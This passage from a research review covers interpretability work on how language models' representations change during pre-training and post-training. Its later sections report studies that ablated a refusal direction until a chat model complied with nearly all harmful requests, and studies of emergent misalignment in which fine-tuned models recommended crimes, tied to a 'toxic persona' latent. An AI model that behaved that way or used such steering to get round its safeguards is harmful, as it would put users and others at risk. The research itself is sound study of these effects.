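| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model shifted from representing pieces of particular words toward representing grammatical classes, and kept changing after its accuracy had leveled off at 4 billion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM 1B, accuracy on agreement barely changed between 55 and 341 billion tokens, but English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share more of their ten most important latents. The latents that Hindi shared with the other languages were mainly for punctuation and parentheses.

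RelIE measures relative importance and ignores the sign of the effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another counts as equally important at both. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating every latent. When they ablated the top ten latents one at a time, RelIE predicted the change in importance between checkpoints with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for decoder length.

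The crosscoder also left out some of what the models use. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, but by 0.54 at the end of training. The method cannot show when any feature in the missing part emerged.

### Three phases of effective rank

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, avoided dictionaries and measured how many directions the activations use. (This is not the team that added toxic text to OLMo's training data.) They collected the final-layer activation vectors for the last token of many passages and found the principal components. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along component *i*, then

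effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

With four components, the result ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one component, to 4, when it is spread evenly.

| Shares of variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 |

Across OLMo and Pythia models, the loss fell steadily while the effective rank went down, up and down again. The rank first collapsed while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still increasing, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The rank then grew two- to threefold. In the last phase, it fell as the variance became concentrated along the leading components again.

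The expansion coincided with memorization of short phrases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured this by comparing Pythia with a simple predictor that finds the longest match for the preceding text in the training data and counts what came next. In 89% of cases, the match was no longer than five tokens. Pythia's probabilities agreed most closely with the predictor's late in the expansion, after which the agreement leveled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came afterward, during compression. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

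The smaller components still matter after compression. Removing the ten leading components from Pythia 1B left its accuracy on the science questions at about 85%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%. Lampinen and colleagues had also found that variance was an unreliable measure of importance in their small networks.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, but they reproduced the three phases in a small linear model where they could change the conditions. Replacing the usual next-token loss with squared error produced only expansion. With the usual loss, compression occurred only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. Language models meet both conditions, though this does not prove that the same process causes the phases in a transformer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training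 in Language Models* (2026) reports that batch size and weight decay, which developers choose, strongly affect effective rank, and that neither effective rank nor similar measures reliably predict a model's performance.

### Effective rank during post-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimization, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

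For supervised fine-tuning, they suspected that the expansion came from memorizing the training examples. They fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on held-out examples from the same set, but not on a different set of instructions. This is consistent with memorization, but the experiment did not test whether the higher rank was responsible.

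Direct preference optimization uses the same form of loss as contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive training also raises the effective rank of image models, which may explain the second increase.

Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model solved more problems than the model before this training when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. The order could reverse like this if, for example, one model had a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solved half the problems and never solved the rest. The first model would solve about 28% with 16 attempts per problem and about 99% with 256, while the second would solve 50% in both cases.

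These changes in the activations did not require similar changes in the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after dozens of post-training stages and found that their effective rank barely changed, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Post-training mainly changed the directions along which the matrices act.

### The output matrix also has to learn

In its last step, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation vector with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. A model can therefore represent something correctly and still give the wrong answer, because training has not yet adjusted the rows so that the correct token scores highest.

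For example, suppose the final vector is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. If the row for "are" is (1, 0) and the row for "is" is (2, 0), "is" scores higher both times, although a probe could read the subject's number from the second coordinate. If training then changes the rows to (1, 1) for "are" and (1, −1) for "is", the model picks the correct verb both times, even though the activations are the same.

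*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) reports such a gap in real models. At step 512, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from Pythia 6.9B's final activations. The model itself still chose between verb forms at chance, even with the unembedding matrix of any other intermediate checkpoint.

To see how the matrix itself develops, they trained a crosscoder on its rows at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the matrix reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo-2 7B, it changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training stage, but this peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Word categories such as animals also became readable from the matrix's rows early. By step 1,000 in Pythia 160M, probes for all 35 categories tested were clearly more accurate than at the start.

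He and colleagues then trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Each fourfold increase in its learning rate halved the step at which the typical latent in the matrix peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what probes could read and what the model's outputs showed closed at step 2,048 with the slowest matrix and by step 1,024 with the others. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They trained only one model for each setting, but this is direct evidence that how fast the unembedding matrix learns can change when an ability seems to appear.

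Indirect effects have the same problem because researchers measure them through the model's output. The earliest checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia triplet, at 1 billion tokens, is close to step 512. A latent with little effect there may already carry useful information that the unembedding matrix cannot yet turn into the right verb. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem because they use activations in a middle layer to date when latents appear.

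### Do the dates agree?

The studies of Pythia can share one timeline.

| Change | Steps | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement rises from near chance to above 90% (1B model) | 64 to 2,000 | 0.04% to 1.4% |
| The unembedding matrix reorganizes | 512 to 1,600 | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| Most lasting latents begin to form | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| The learning rate reaches its maximum, around the end of the collapse in effective rank | about 1,430 | 1% |
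| Latents for the preceding token appear | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Most induction latents appear | 10,000 to 100,000 | 7% to 70% |

The early dates agree closely, but they are not independent. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, and most of these changes happened during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising. This shared schedule could explain the agreement. When He and colleagues halved the warm-up period in a small model, the unembedding matrix still changed at the same time. Nobody has run the same test for the latents or the effective rank.

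The later stages are harder to match. Ge and colleagues report that models learn text statistics before most latents form, while Li, Agrawal and colleagues find that memorization peaks well afterward. These results are compatible because the first concerns single tokens and pairs, and the second mostly phrases of four or five tokens. Ge and colleagues also found that the space taken up by their latents shrank and then grew, much like the first two phases of effective rank, but they did not report a later compression. They measured latents in a middle layer rather than variance in the last one, and none of these studies applied both measurements to the same activations.

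Even if two changes happened at exactly the same time, that would not show that one caused the other. Better factual recall during compression, for example, could result from the compression, cause it, or share a cause with it. To find out, researchers would have to prevent the compression in one of two otherwise identical training runs, which is expensive for all but the smallest models.

### Whether small models stand for large ones

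Some trends depend on a model's size. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether distances between activation vectors mainly reflect the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to predict the next token. In models whose activation vectors have up to 1,024 numbers, the late layers gradually lost this property during training, even as the loss kept improving. Models whose vectors have at least 2,048 numbers kept it throughout. In the Pythia family, the boundary falls between the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The small models still had the predictive structure, but a few dominant directions obscured it, and removing those directions made the distances reflect it again.

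Xu later replaced this preprint with *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which does not repeat the contrast. The paper examined the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. In ten models with up to about 8 billion parameters, changes along these directions moved the scores of all tokens less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. These directions often separate the few most likely continuations, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Distances between activation vectors therefore need careful interpretation, because two vectors can be close together and still lead to different predictions.

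A trend that appears in models of about a billion parameters may not appear in larger ones. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared two probes that read information from the prompt in different ways. Over training, one became less accurate relative to the other in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, but not in Pythia 6.9B.

Frontier models differ from Pythia in more than size. Most of the K2-Horizon models, for example, learned from about 77 times as much text as Pythia, a large share of it written by other models. Few public models have enough early checkpoints for comparison. Ge and colleagues could not test their two-phase account on BLOOM or OLMo because neither had checkpoints early enough to capture the transition. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish checkpoints, so outsiders cannot check whether most lasting latents in those models also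 begin to form within the first 1% of training.

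## Comparing base models with their chat and reasoning versions

Post-training starts from the weights of a base model, so at first the two models have identical activations. Researchers can therefore take a direction from the base model and test it in the chat model without translating it. If it still works, post-training has probably kept the representation. The model's behavior may still change, because later layers can come to use the same representation differently.

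Effective rank, which Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked through post-training, does not identify which features changed. Finding that out requires comparisons of particular features.

### Facts, truth and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two models built on it. Meta's Instruct version had gone through every stage of post-training, while the Tülu project's version had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only.

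To find where the models store facts, Du and colleagues gave each model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the activation vector at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information was. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. One set came from the Tülu fine-tuning data, so the result also holds for facts that appeared in post-training. But they set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which would hide small changes in less important places.

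The researchers then copied vectors from one model into another. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

The base model's representation of truthfulness transferred well to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation vector for false statements from the average for true ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate on the Instruct model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. The two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on all six datasets tested.

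The direction also worked for steering. Let *P* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements. If steering raises it to *P*′, the effect is

(*P*′ − *P*) / (1 − *P*),

the share of the largest possible increase. A rise from −0.8 to 0.82, for example, gives 1.62/1.8, or 0.9. In the Instruct model, the base direction scored 0.90 on cities and the model's own direction scored 0.88. These tests used short, unambiguous statements and asked the model to label them. They show that the model kept a representation of whether a statement is true, which is a different matter from whether it tells the truth in conversation.

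To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted the average vector for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. They added this direction to the activations for harmless requests to see whether the model would refuse, and ablated it for harmful requests to see whether the model would comply. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

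| Model | Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 1% | 21% |
| Base | Base | 59% | 17% |
| SFT | No intervention | 1% | 99% |
| SFT | SFT | 100% | 79% |
| SFT | Base | 85% | 99% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% | 36% |
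| Instruct | Base | 8% | 95% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This is clearly true for the Instruct model but less clear for the SFT model. The base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. It did not stop the model from refusing harmful ones, but even the SFT model's own direction reduced those refusals only from 99% to 79%.

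The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless topics rather than the decision to refuse. Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that a refusal direction from a chat model also works in its base model. This suggests that the base model can already turn such a direction into a refusal, but that harmful requests rarely move its activations in that direction.

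Du and colleagues also investigated why post-trained models express different levels of confidence from base models. They examined entropy neurons, which make the next-token probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference.

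### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated whether this behavior depends on something already present in the base model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

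The reasoning model first generated solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where those solutions backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on the solutions and recorded their activations at layer 10. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the average activation shortly before backtracking and subtracting the average over comparable positions in all the text. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Using these earlier tokens makes the direction less likely to represent only the word "Wait".

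The researchers added each direction to each model's activations as it wrote, and measured backtracking by counting how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is very high for vectors with 4,096 entries, since random ones would be almost perpendicular.

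Ward and colleagues also tested whether any large enough disturbance could make a reasoning model reconsider. They tried random noise, the average activation vector, amplified activations, and directions computed from other steps of reasoning. All had weaker effects than the backtracking direction, although noise did make the model write "Wait" more often. The base-derived direction did not work by directly raising the score of "wait" through the unembedding matrix. Directions from later layers did raise that score, but were less effective for steering.

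The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how later layers respond to a direction the base model already had. We do not know what the direction represents. It is active in many contexts, including some without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. It is probably one of several signals that contribute to backtracking. The base model was also reading text written by the reasoning model, so its activations may reflect a property of that text that it would seldom produce itself, such as an argument that is going badly. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and describe the result mainly as an existence proof.

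### How crosscoders invented chat-only concepts

Du and Ward chose in advance which features to compare. A crosscoder can search for differences without this step, and early results suggested that chat models had thousands of concepts their base models lacked. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's sparsity penalty had produced most of these apparent differences.

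A standard crosscoder trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version learned 3,176 chat-only latents, meaning latents whose decoder vectors for the base model had a length near zero. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can produce such latents in two ways, even for concepts that both models represent.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and let the penalty be 0.8 times the sum of the two decoder lengths. For the chat model, the crosscoder chooses the length *d* that minimizes

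(1 − *d*)² + 0.8*d*,

which is 0.6. For the base model it minimizes (0.3 − *d*)² + 0.8*d*, and the best length is 0. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's weaker version of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second, latent decoupling, can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with length 1 in each model has a penalty factor of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together have factors of 1 each, which also add to 2. The loss is the same, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in their crosscoder.

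To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent's activations *f*(*x*) and its chat direction **d**, and finds the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ ‖β *f*(*x*) **d** − **y**(*x*)‖²,

where **y** is either the part of a model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructs or the part it misses. The ratio of β for the base model to β for the chat model shows how much of the concept the base model contains. In the shrinkage example, the ratio for the error is 0.3, because that much of the concept remains unexplained in the base model. In the decoupling example, the ratio for the reconstruction is 1, because the base-only latent supplies the whole concept. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific only if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents failed.

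They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the 100 × *n* strongest latent activations in a batch of *n* inputs and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize length, so the base model's vector can keep its length of 0.3. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of the limited activations instead of one. The new crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were truly chat-specific. The correction also worked for models from the Llama 3 family.

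Many of the remaining latents had clear meanings. One was strongly active after the user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive after the user wrote that it is in Paris. Another had an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Separate latents responded to stereotypes, jokes, requests for dangerous instructions, requests to rewrite a text, and requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

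To test whether these latents affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added the chat version of selected latents to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. Over the first nine tokens examined, the half of the selected latents with the largest difference in decoder length closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the difference in length did not predict which latents mattered.

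Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Its latents together closed 78% of the gap early in a response but only 59% over full responses, where the part it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. In the follow-up post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap over full responses. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the improvement did not come from a larger dictionary.

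A chat-specific latent need not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active in new situations. The truthfulness results suggest that the base model may well represent false statements about the Eiffel Tower, but it may not activate that representation at the marker where the chat model's reply begins.

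Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B one after another with those of the chat model and asked the resulting hybrids who had trained them. The early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Gemma only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues explain that the replaced layers had begun to represent the speaker as a chatbot, while the remaining base layers filled in ChatGPT, the most familiar chatbot from the pre-training text.

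### How large is the change?

Two ways of measuring the total change can give very different answers. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat. Chopra compared activation vectors before and after training, then passed both sets through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting sparse codes (lists of latent activations).

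The raw vectors' average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96, while that of the sparse codes fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial reorganization. But a cosine similarity near 1 can correspond to a considerable change. If two vectors have the same length and the angle between them is θ, the length of their difference, as a share of the length of either vector, is

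√(2 − 2 cos θ).

A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and the difference between the two vectors is √0.04, or 20%, of their length. The table shows this calculation for layer 22, the deepest layer tested.

| Training task | Raw cosine | Angle | Length of the change | Sparse-code cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.980 | 11° | 20% | 0.707 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 15° | 25% | 0.708 |
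| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 16° | 28% | 0.557 |

Raw cosine can also understate a change because activation vectors often share a large component that depends little on the input. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share a first component of 10, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the parts that vary with the input, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses a similar problem by separately measuring an autoencoder's error after removing the direction along which activations vary most. The same separation would make Chopra's raw comparison more informative.

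The low similarity of the sparse codes could therefore reflect a real reorganization, or it could mean that the dictionary, trained on the original model, no longer fits the fine-tuned one. Comparing how well the autoencoder reconstructs the old and new activations would test this directly, but Chopra does not report the reconstruction error after fine-tuning. Evidence from other models is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders usually transfer between base and chat models. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an autoencoder trained on base GPT-4o to post-trained versions of the model. But when Dumas and colleagues used a base autoencoder to look for chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B, they could not interpret the ones they found.

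Sparse codes can also exaggerate a change even when the dictionary still fits. For example, an autoencoder might have two latents whose directions are 30 degrees apart and activate only the one closer to the input vector. A vector 10 degrees from the first latent activates that latent, but turning the vector 11 degrees toward the second activates the second instead. The cosine between the original and turned vectors is 0.98, but the cosine between their codes is 0. Researchers could measure this effect by turning the original activations 11 degrees in random directions and seeing how far the codes' similarity falls. If it also fell to about 0.7, they could infer little from the safety-training result about what the model had learned. Without this control and the reconstruction error, they cannot interpret a similarity of 0.557 as the share of concepts that fine-tuning rewrote.

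Chopra's finding that safety training mainly disrupts early layers is weaker still. It is based on 30 disrupted latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but the analysis selected the ten most disrupted latents for each unusual direction of change. It found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so the totals reflect the number of directions, not how many latents changed.

Fine-tuning for a specialist field also leaves much of a model's activity unchanged. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models from three families with the models they were built from, using 100 million tokens of medical articles. They recorded which neurons were active and found only small differences, measured by edit distance. This measure can understate the change because insertions and deletions can match one neuron's activity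 with a neighbor's. For example, 0101 and 1010 differ at all four neurons, but two edits turn one into the other.

Tanwar and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changed the weights. It added new directions mostly in the MLP layers and mainly amplified existing ones in the attention heads. Removing these changes from the medical Llama model cut its average accuracy on medical questions from 72% to 25%. For the medical version of Phi-3.5, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%, possibly because it was fine-tuned from a model that was already instruction-tuned.

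### The layers that change most

Even correctly measuring the size of the changes would not show which ones matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters separately on judging sentiment, answering questions and translating. For each layer, they measured how much the attention patterns and activations had changed, and how much the layer's connections contributed to the task.

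To measure each connection's contribution, they used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted input, such as a review with the sentiment words masked. They then checked the top 400 connections by actually replacing their signals. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The selected connections clearly mattered more, but the large effect of replacing random ones shows that others mattered too.

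The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of each network. Li, Sen and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak, but they base this mainly on comparing the two distributions and do not report a correlation.

Their measure also captures how important a layer is to the task, not how important the change in that layer is. A layer that recognizes negative words may be essential for judging sentiment even if fine-tuning doesn't change it. To find out which changes matter, one would have to put the base model's activations or weights back into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and measure how much performance on the task drops.

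They did intervene on training in another experiment. Fine-tuning on one task often made a model worse at another, especially when the two tasks relied on many of the same connections. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in all nine cases tested, by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A small part of a network can therefore cause a large side effect, regardless of where fine-tuning changes the network most.

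### Behavior fades before representations do

The amount of fine-tuning also affects what a comparison finds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed fine-tuning in a transformer with 12.6 million parameters, trained on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely.

Each sequence in the grammar starts as a single hidden symbol. The grammar replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels, producing 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each of which could become any of six pairs at every level. The six pairs are like synonyms for the symbol. No pair can come from two different symbols, so the tokens fully determine the hidden symbols above them.

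After pre-training on this grammar, the model continued training on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The three deleted pairs never appeared in the new data, but nothing in it contradicted them.

Luo and colleagues tracked behavior by letting the model write sequences and measuring the share of deleted pairs, which soon fell from about half to nearly zero. To track representations, they replaced a permitted pair in the model's input with a deleted synonym and compared the activation vectors. The similarity was still close to 1 when the model stopped writing deleted pairs, and it began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could still use deleted pairs in its input to predict what came next.

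The two kinds of forgetting, loss of behavior and loss of representations, have different causes, which Luo and colleagues separated by changing the learning rate η. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps. If the updates have random signs, they partly cancel, and it moves only about η√*t*. Moving a distance *D* therefore takes about *D*/η steps in the first case and (*D*/η)² in the second. Tripling the learning rate makes the first process three times as fast and the second nine times as fast. At three learning rates, the loss of behavior followed the first rule and the loss of representations followed the second.

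The deleted representations therefore seem to decay through accumulated noise, not because training continues to work against them. To check this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights strongly enough toward their original values preserved the representations, while strong weight decay made them disappear sooner.

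A similar separation appeared in a small transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its activations distinguished coherent French from shuffled words until after that step. When Luo and colleagues reintroduced French early enough, the model recovered it immediately. An English-Turkish model gave similar results, but two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed the separation only in some cases. The study did not test reinforcement learning.

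A chat model may therefore still have the representations behind one of its base model's behaviors, even if it no longer shows that behavior. Luo and colleagues suggest this is true of models whose suppressed abilities return under unusual prompts. Comparing two finished models can detect these representations, but finding out whether they are stable or slowly decaying requires checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

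Comparing a model before and after post-training can provide stronger evidence that it reused a representation than that it learned a new one. If a direction from the base model produces the expected behavior in the post-trained model, the representation must have survived in a form that later layers can use. If the direction doesn't produce that behavior, the model may have learned a new concept, but the old representation may instead have rotated, or later layers may have stopped responding to it. The researchers may also have estimated the direction badly, as is possible for refusal in a base model that seldom refuses.

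Released models also differ from their base models in many ways at once, including the data, the chat format and the training method, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused a change. Dumas and colleagues propose testing the comparison methods on models that researchers have changed in a known way, for example by training them on documents containing invented facts.

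## Fine-tuning on narrow data and the existing representations it uses

Dumas and colleagues propose scoring comparison methods on whether they find a cause that researchers already know. Models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples with a single theme allow this kind of test. Many researchers also train a second copy on harmless examples from the same field, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of the topic.

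Some of these test models learn an invented fact from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others learn to hint at a secret word without saying it. In subliminal learning, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model that prefers cats comes to prefer cats too. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

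### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they framed the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it.

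In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. They generated wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found that training GPT-4o on any of the eight sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on the wrong car advice, for example, the model responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned the reasoning model o3-mini. A reward is a single score, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

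They looked for it using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that affected misalignment most while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

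The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pre-training text and to jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other latents relate to sarcasm and have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire produced factual errors.

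These results suggest why fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior on other subjects. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening its representation lowers the training loss. But the same character also behaves badly on subjects that aren't in the fine-tuning data.

The toxic persona latent could also serve as a warning sign. In the main experiments, its change in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, whereas misaligned answers to the test questions appeared only once that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew which behavior they were looking for. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was among the top 100, but someone would still have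 had to recognize its importance.

Reversing the misalignment took little data. A model misaligned by insecure code was trained for 35 more steps, with four examples in each. It then gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time if the new examples were secure code, and 0.5% of the time if they were correct health advice. Even after longer training, the model given health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code, so it had kept part of the narrow habit. Luo and colleagues found that a behavior can disappear long before the representations behind it, so this quick recovery does not show that the toxic persona had fallen back to its original strength in every context.

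An autoencoder trained on pre-training text describes every change in terms of features found in that text, so it may miss anything that fine-tuning created. The steering results show that existing features are enough to control the behavior, but they don't establish whether fine-tuning also created new ones.

### Tracing persona features to web text

If these features existed before fine-tuning, some part of the earlier training must have produced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated which documents might be responsible. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

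The researchers ranked the latents by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned copy than in the aligned copy. Most of the top 200 had no obvious connection to alignment. Across the four models, the researchers chose 126 latents whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, mockery and manipulation. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. The strongest, a latent in Gemma 3 for jailbreaks that demand an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest latent in Qwen reached only 16%.

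Latents chosen at random from the top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions helped to find influential ones. How much a latent changed did not predict the effect of steering with it. Li, Sen and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between how much a layer changed and how important it was.

To trace where the latents came from, Vetter and colleagues measured how strongly 23 influential latents responded to a million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics. The documents with the highest average activations included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Latents for sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical writing on almost any subject. The developers of the four models have not published their training text, so these documents come from an open collection that probably resembles it. A document can also activate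 a latent strongly without having helped to create it, so researchers would have to add or remove such documents during pre-training to establish whether they contributed.

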